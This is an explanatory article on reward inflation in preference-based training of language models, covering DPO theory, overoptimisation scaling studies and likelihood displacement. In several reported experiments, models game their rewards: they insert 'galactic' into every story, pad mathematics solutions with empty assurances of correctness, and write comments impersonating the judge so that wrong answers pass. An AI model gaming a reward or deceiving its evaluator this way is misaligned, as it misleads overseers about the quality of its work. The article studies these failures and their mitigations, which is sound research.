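# Reward inflation in preference-based training of language models: its causes, clipping and adaptive coefficients, and the choice of preferred answer

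## What is the reward in preference-based training, and what does it mean for it to inflate?

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. Each prompt in the training data comes with two answers and a label marking the better one, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. It suits qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which people recognise easily but cannot write as a formula.

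Preference training is now one of several stages of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on raw text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Checkable rewards now dominate in mathematics and code. For open-ended work such as counselling or fiction, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that preference models remain valuable because a written rubric covers only what its writers thought of. The training recipe for the open Olmo 3 models still includes a preference stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

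Every form of preference training uses a number, called the reward, as a stand-in for the quality of an answer. Depending on the method, the reward comes from a separate network or from the language model's own probabilities. In either case, it can rise for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Papers also call the two answers "chosen" and "rejected", or "winner" and "loser". "Preferred" means only that the answer is better than the alternative. Lambert notes that both answers may be correct, or both wrong.

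The labels are also noisy. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73 per cent among OpenAI's labellers. They also trained ten scoring models on one widely used dataset and averaged their scores. In roughly a quarter of the pairs, the average score favoured the answer the human had rejected.

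To learn from such pairs, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and it turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, two points 88 per cent, and five points more than 99 per cent.

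The Bradley-Terry model predicts which of two answers to a prompt will be preferred from the difference between their scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 101 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This equivalence makes the method possible, but it also means that a scoring model's scores can rise by the same amount for every answer to a prompt without changing its loss.

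### Two routes from pairs to a trained model

In the older method, developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number per answer. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. They then train the language model with reinforcement learning, often using an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

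A penalty limits how far the language model may move. It compares the trained model π with a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and the whole objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over those same answers, so it is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Developers use the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

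Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO needs two models in memory and classic RLHF needs four. In the original summarisation test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. However, the survey also reports that DPO is less robust to noisy labels and to prompts unlike those in its training data.

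### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and asks which model would maximise it. Writing the KL term out and dividing everything by −β turns the problem into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log ( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this expression would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so it needs dividing by its own sum, Z(x). That sum depends on the prompt and the reward but not on π, and the division changes the objective only by a constant. The best possible model is therefore:

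π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The formula is useless for direct calculation, since Z(x) runs over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

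r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term now stands by itself, and it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of the optimum yields the DPO loss for one pair:

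L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

### Implicit reward, reward margin and β

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) calls this difference the "implicit margin". With a separate reward model, the margin is the difference between its scores for the two answers.

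An invented pair shows the arithmetic. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −38. The trained model begins as a copy of the reference and then changes:

| | Start | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −42 | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability, rejected answer | −38 | −41 | −61 |
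| Implicit reward, preferred answer | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answer | 0 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.127 |

The loss falls from column to column, even though the preferred answer is only about one-twentieth as likely in the last column as it was at the start. The margin still grew because the rejected answer's probability fell by a much larger factor.

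The updates shrink as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one with a weight of σ(−margin), which falls from 0.50 to 0.38 to 0.12 in this example. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest weight. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

β enters twice, as the price of leaving the reference model and as the unit in which the implicit reward comes out. With β at 0.5, the log-probabilities in the middle column would give a margin of 2.5 instead of 0.5, from the same model and the same answers. Margins from runs with different β are therefore not comparable. Read the other way, a margin of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20 at β = 0.1 but only by 4 at β = 0.5, which is why a small β lets the model travel further. *The Principles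 of Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that at small β the outputs lose diversity and training may become unstable or prone to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward.

### Where the two answers come from

The loss does not specify where y⁺ and y⁻ come from. A standard answer comes from outside the model being trained, for example a human writer or an answer key. A self-generated answer is sampled from the model itself or an earlier version of it. A teacher answer comes from a different model, usually a stronger one.

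Recipes combine these sources in different ways. The table compares the original DPO recipe, the multi-round method Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), the DPO baseline in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), and the self-rewarding method of *Just Say What You Want* (2024). It also includes the two kinds of pair used to train Olmo 3, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes them.

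| Recipe | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Self-generated | Self-generated | Human labellers |
| SPIN | Standard | Self-generated | A fixed rule: the standard answer wins |
| *Beyond Reasoning* | Standard (ground truth) | Self-generated: the most frequent wrong answer in 16 samples | The answer key |
| *Just Say What You Want* | Self-generated, by a "good" version of the model | Self-generated, by a "bad" version | Which version wrote it |
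| Olmo 3, 125,000 "delta learning" pairs | Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | A much smaller outside model (Qwen3-0.6B) | Which model wrote it |
| Olmo 3, judged pairs | One of 23 open-source models | Another model from the same pool | GPT-4.1 |

Several of these recipes label an answer as preferred because of its source, without anyone comparing the two texts. They assume that one source gives better answers, which may not be true for a given pair. The loss is the same whether or not the preferred answer is actually better.

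The answers in published datasets often come from a model other than the one being trained. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with Anthropic's public dialogue data, whose answers came from a large model that they could not identify. They first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers alone and used the result as the reference, so that those answers would not be improbable under it. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference, so interpreting it requires knowing how the reference was trained.

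### Three kinds of rising reward

Reward inflation is a rise in a reward or a reward margin without a matching rise in measured quality. Quality is measured outside the training objective, for example by a benchmark score or by how often judges pick the model's answer over a baseline. These measurements are estimates. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 67 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on its instructions, and the humans agreed with one another in 65 per cent.

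Three different things fit the definition, and what follows keeps them apart by name: score drift, margin growth and overoptimisation.

In score drift, a reward model's scores for a fixed set of answers change as it trains. Wang and colleagues plot an example captioned "Reward inflation during training". They trained a reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons. Its scores rose during training, with jumps around steps 5,000 and 10,000, at the ends of passes through the data, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers hardly changed.

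The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because raising both scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Oddly, the training loss fell over the same period, even though it depends only on the gaps between scores. Memorisation probably explains part of the fall. Wang and colleagues found that after the first pass through the data, performance kept improving on the training pairs but stalled or declined on the test pairs.

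Raising the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't harm the language model trained on them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount lead to the same optimal model. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also subtract the average score of all the answers to a prompt from each answer's score, which removes the increase. The risk is that someone reading the chart will mistake the rising scores for progress.

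Margin growth occurs in DPO and related methods. In the standard version, the answer pairs stay fixed while the language model, which also scores the answers, changes. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) tracks a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Eurus-7B, under DPO and two other preference losses, KTO and NCA. With all three, the margin kept widening and the implicit reward of the rejected answers kept falling. With DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred answers also fell and ended below zero, as in the last column of the invented example; with KTO and NCA it stayed positive. The final implicit reward of the preferred answers was highest with KTO, then NCA, then DPO, and benchmark performance followed the same order. Because this comparison covers only three algorithms on one model, it is at most weak evidence of a link. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows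 a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin also widened while the preferred answers' log-probability drifted down.

The DPO loss falls as the margin widens, so a widening margin is not in itself a sign of inflation. Widening counts as inflation once the model's newly generated answers stop improving. Measuring the margin cannot detect this, because training computes it on stored answers.

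In overoptimisation, unlike in score drift, the reward model stays fixed and the answers change. The language model learns to write whatever scores well, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps against a reward model for clinical counselling and, separately, against another for creative writing. Both reward scores kept rising, but on outside benchmarks counselling fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and creative writing from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

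DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it is harder to say what overoptimisation would look like there. Rafailov and colleagues raised the question in 2023, after noticing a slight fall in their dialogue model's win rate during training. They left open whether the fall was due to overoptimisation.

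## Which experiments show the reward rising while quality stalls?

Human raters can check whether a rising reward reflects better answers, but collecting enough ratings at every stage of a run is expensive. Most experiments instead use a larger model as the rater, or use mathematics problems with an answer key.

### History: reward models, 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers. The gold model defines quality in this setup, so the proxy is wrong wherever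 the two scores disagree.

The researchers used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling to optimise the proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This shifts the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

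With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly the gain shrinks with further optimisation. The formulas put the peak gold score at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold score.

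Larger proxies had a smaller b. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, although later methods such as PAR (Preference As Reward) bound the reward model's score itself. In these runs the penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

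Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking answers with high proxy scores then partly picks answers with high noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Its rise is a fraction of the proxy's, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances (one half if the two are equal). Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

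### History: DPO-type methods, 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether DPO and similar methods overoptimise. The researchers trained Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, each for one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the reference summaries in the dataset.

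They tried three objectives, all of which use the same reward margin m:

| Objective | Loss on one pair | Effect of widening the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Always lowers the loss, by less and less |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | (m − 1)² | Raises the loss once m passes 1 |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − m) | Makes no difference once m passes 1 |

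The experiments used seven values of β for each objective and model size to vary how far the model could move from the reference model. The win rate rose with KL divergence at first, then fell as looser limits made the summaries worse. Runs with loose limits reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data, after which the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept growing.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once under all three objectives. Models trained with IPO overoptimised least, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 and a simple quadratic in d both fitted these win rates, so the exact shape of the curve is not well established. A smaller test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data showed similar trends. Models trained with SPIN, which uses repeated rounds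 of training, can also decline after a peak.

The metrics available during training barely predicted the win rate. With DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures; among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

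As the implicit reward of the preferred answers fell, the win rate first improved and then declined, so this reward was also hard to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) conclude that some fall is normal and even necessary for improvement.

### Newer experiments with larger gold models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It gives an upper limit on the gain in gold score:

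gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

In the experiments, the amount of data, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √log M, which grows by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact law is uncertain there. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues simulated optimisation by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, so the law still needs testing in actual training.

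The decline does not appear in every experiment. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which tracks proxy and gold rewards through training, reports no fall in the gold reward under best-of-n sampling up to n = 256 and no clear overoptimisation in an early reinforcement learning trial. Sampling 256 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 4.5, less than half the divergence Gao and colleagues reached, so the gold reward may peak at a higher value.

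In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested training on fresh preference pairs instead of a fixed dataset. Their proxies are generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers and write which is better. At each update, the model in training wrote two new stories for each prompt, the proxy chose one, and the model was trained on that preference with the DPO loss. A frozen 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, rated the results but took no part in this training. The proxies were trained earlier on the gold judge's verdicts.

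The training judge's ratings and the gold ratings diverged most clearly when the model and its judge each had 4 billion parameters and the judge reasoned in writing before deciding. Between steps 320 and 460, the model's rating under the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The training judge would therefore prefer the later model's stories to the earlier model's about 72 per cent of the time, and the gold judge would do so about 15 per cent of the time.

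The size of that change is less certain than its direction, because the gold rating was still 577 at step 450, only ten steps before the end, and the curve comes from a single run. Across eight matched configurations, models trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak gold rating and the end of the run, compared with 60 points for models trained by judges that answered immediately.

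The reasoning judges were more accurate than the immediate-answer judges on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the immediate-answer judges produced the higher gold peak in seven of the eight configurations. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent. A judge's accuracy on existing stories is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its scores will remain when a model is trained to raise them.

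Two other results complicate earlier findings. First, with reasoning judges, larger models peaked sooner: the 8-billion-parameter model at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that model size barely affected where the peak came, but they measured KL distance while Raychev and colleagues counted steps, so the findings may be compatible. Second, weakening the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model helped. With an immediate-answer judge, the gold rating was highest at the smallest β tested, 0.002, and lowest at the largest, 0.1. Those runs ended after 260 steps, possibly too early to show a decline.

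### Experiments with an answer key

Mathematics problems need no gold judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using the answer key in the reward. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. This is not strictly preference training, because it scores one answer at a time, but the reward is also a learned stand-in for quality.

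Accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90, almost matching a run with access to the correct answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

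Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw answers for 10 per cent of prompts and declined only slightly at 1 per cent, even though it judged the remaining prompts unaided. Rentschler and Roberts tested this method on problems with short numerical answers, and it may not carry over to essays or advice, which have no answer key.

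Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same gap between reward and quality with a stronger model and harder problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the judgements. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

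In this baseline setup, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73 per cent and then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with correctness. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time. The reward rose on the held-out problems too, so checking it on unseen prompts would not have exposed the failure. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept accuracy close to its peak for much longer.

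Kenton and colleagues also tried a reward based on preferences. The judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. They had hoped that showing a correct solution alongside a wrong one would make the judge harder to fool, but the model exploited this reward faster than a baseline with the same total number of judgements. They attribute this to the judge choosing between solutions for reasons other than correctness.

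This preliminary run used the full dataset without setting aside problems for validation, and the researchers did not examine the solutions in detail. It shows that comparing answers does not automatically make a reward safer, but it is too little evidence to rank pairwise rewards below single-answer rewards in general.

### When the measure of quality is itself a model

Outside mathematics, the evidence that quality has stalled usually comes from another model's scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures the gap between the proxy and gold models but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Any flaw the two models share raises both scores, so it looks like an improvement, and the experiment reveals the inflation too late or not at all.

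The opposite error is also possible. The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs, but those were human-written stories. Late in the language model's training, the judge rated machine-written stories of a kind it had not been trained on, so some of the fall in its ratings could be due to rating errors.

Answers can also get a high gold rating despite obvious defects. In one setup, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. A judge that sees only two answers to one prompt cannot detect this repetition across prompts.

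A second judge provides a partial check on the gold reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two gold reward models had a correlation of 0.925, and a separate judge agreed with the gold reward on 87 per cent of the pairs it decided. Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the stories from models trained with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

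Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they come from the same family, as the Qwen3 judges do. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in model judges, found that GPT and Claude models rate answers from their own families too favourably. It also warns that simply replacing human ratings with another model's ratings makes the test circular.

Length is the best-documented shared bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in training data, and both RLHF and DPO teach models to write longer answers. People share the bias, though perhaps less strongly. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 17.3 per cent in model judges and 12.9 per cent in humans. Kenton and colleagues found that, without a word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won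 on almost all prompts.

A common correction is the length-controlled win rate. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it for AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, a logistic regression separates the effect of length on the judge's choices from the effect of quality. The length difference is then set to zero, which gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. An invented example with three successive checkpoints shows why this matters. The judge's log-odds of preferring the model's answer are the sum of the two terms:

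| Checkpoint | Quality term | Length term | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 65% | 55% |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 65% | 65% |

The raw win rate rises from A to B even though the answers get longer without getting better. It then levels off from B to C, while the answers improve and get shorter.

Correcting scores for length can also make progress look like a stall. If an answer is longer because it includes a step the reader needs, the correction removes some real quality from its score. Reporting both raw and length-controlled scores helps. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which compares ways of controlling length during training, reports both and repeats the comparison with another judge. The paper's method stayed ahead of rival length-control methods under all of these checks.

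Length does not account for the whole decline, however. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance, but the win rate still peaked and then fell.

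## Why can the reward margin grow without better answers?

Because the DPO loss depends only on the reward margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely, as in the earlier example. A second invented pair shows how much this leaves open. With β = 0.1, the table compares two possible results of training on it:

| | Reference model | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −50 | −58 | −45 |
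| Log-probability, rejected answer | −60 | −120 | −107 |
| Implicit reward, preferred answer | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answer | 0 | −6.0 | −4.7 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |

The preferred answer is about 3,000 times less likely than under the reference model in result A, and about 150 times more likely in result B. The losses are equal because both log-probabilities are 13 higher in B, which leaves the reward margin unchanged. Further training is unlikely to turn A into B, since the weight on the pair's updates has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0055.

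*ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, recorded a similar imbalance in a real DPO run. The implicit reward of the preferred answers rose briefly and then sank to about +2, while the reward of the rejected answers fell to −25. Almost all of the margin of 27 came from making rejected answers less likely. Unlike in result A, the preferred answers still ended up more likely than under the reference model.

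### Pairs that always get the same label

The labels explain why the margin can keep growing. Suppose that a share η of people prefer the first answer in a pair to the second. If u is the model's reward margin between them, the average DPO loss is:

−η log σ(u) − (1 − η) log σ(−u)

The slope of this loss is σ(u) − η, which is zero at u = log[η/(1 − η)]. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives this optimum. If four in five people prefer the first answer, the optimal margin is about 1.4. If 99 in 100 do, it is about 4.6. The margin of 5.2 in the invented pair would be optimal if 181 of 182 people agreed. If everyone agrees, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum.

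Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so every preference in them is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of an answer that 80 per cent of people prefer. With three labels, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three favour it. If they do, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal model gives the other answer a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. Labelling errors don't prevent this when each pair has one label, because a wrong label also pulls the margin towards infinity, but in the wrong direction.

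Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider an idealised model with a separate parameter for every answer and assume that each answer appears in only one pair. They prove that the loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of the rejected answers goes to zero and the preferred answers keep some probability, however little. The optimal solutions therefore include models that put nearly all their probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data. β affects how quickly training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

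Real models share parameters between answers, and developers stop training after a few passes over the data, so the margin stays finite in practice. The theorem shows that the loss favours a larger margin, but it is little help in predicting how much the margin will grow in a given run. Fisch and colleagues argue that the idealised case is still fairly realistic, because models have billions of parameters and datasets have one or a few labels per pair.

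The Bradley-Terry loss also pushes a separate reward model toward an infinite gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models usually underfit their data, which keeps the gap finite and allows the KL penalty to hold the policy near the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

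Label smoothing gives the reward margin a finite optimum by treating each label as wrong with a small probability ε. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], or about 4.6 when ε is 0.01. *VPO* (2024), which adjusts the loss to the number of votes each answer received, reports that DPO's margin diverged during training while its own smoothed version converged. Clipped losses also remove the incentive to widen the margin indefinitely.

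### Why both probabilities can fall together

Even if the margin grows without limit, the preferred answer could still become more likely. Whether it does depends on how training on one answer affects the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this effect "gradient entanglement" in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Let g⁻ be the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO update moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, with these approximate effects:

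change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

C is a positive number, the learning rate times β times the weight on the pair. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the two answers require similar parameter changes. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a margin change proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The separate changes can have either sign, as these invented values show:

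| ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | g⁺·g⁻ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C | +9C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +1C | +3C |

Only the top row matches what developers usually want. In the middle row, the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the bottom row, the rejected answer becomes more likely, which is a safety problem if that answer is harmful. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained on pairs of Reddit summaries. The two log-probabilities fell together in a run with Llama 3 8B and rose together in a run with Mistral 7B, especially near the end. The rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both fall.

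Shared wording makes the two answers' gradients similar. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer's probability rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but fell when both continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they shared a longer ending.

An analysis of a simplified model explains the pattern token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). An update doesn't change the probability of the tokens before the point where the two answers differ, and it makes the preferred token at that point more likely. The identical tokens after it become less likely, because training raises and lowers the probability of the same tokens in almost the same context. If the shared ending is long enough, these losses outweigh the gain and the preferred answer as a whole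 becomes less likely.

The equations are approximate. In the sentiment experiment, the preferred answer's probability fell even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too loose. The experiment therefore supports the link with shared wording better than it supports the exact threshold.

Once a preferred answer starts to become less likely during training, the decline may not reverse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred answers through four passes over the data. Of those that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept becoming less likely in each of the next three.

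### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

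Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest falls during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
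| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The last case is benign because only the spelling or spacing changed. In the other three, tokens with a different or opposite meaning gained probability. One-token answers have no shared ending, so shared wording can't be the only cause.

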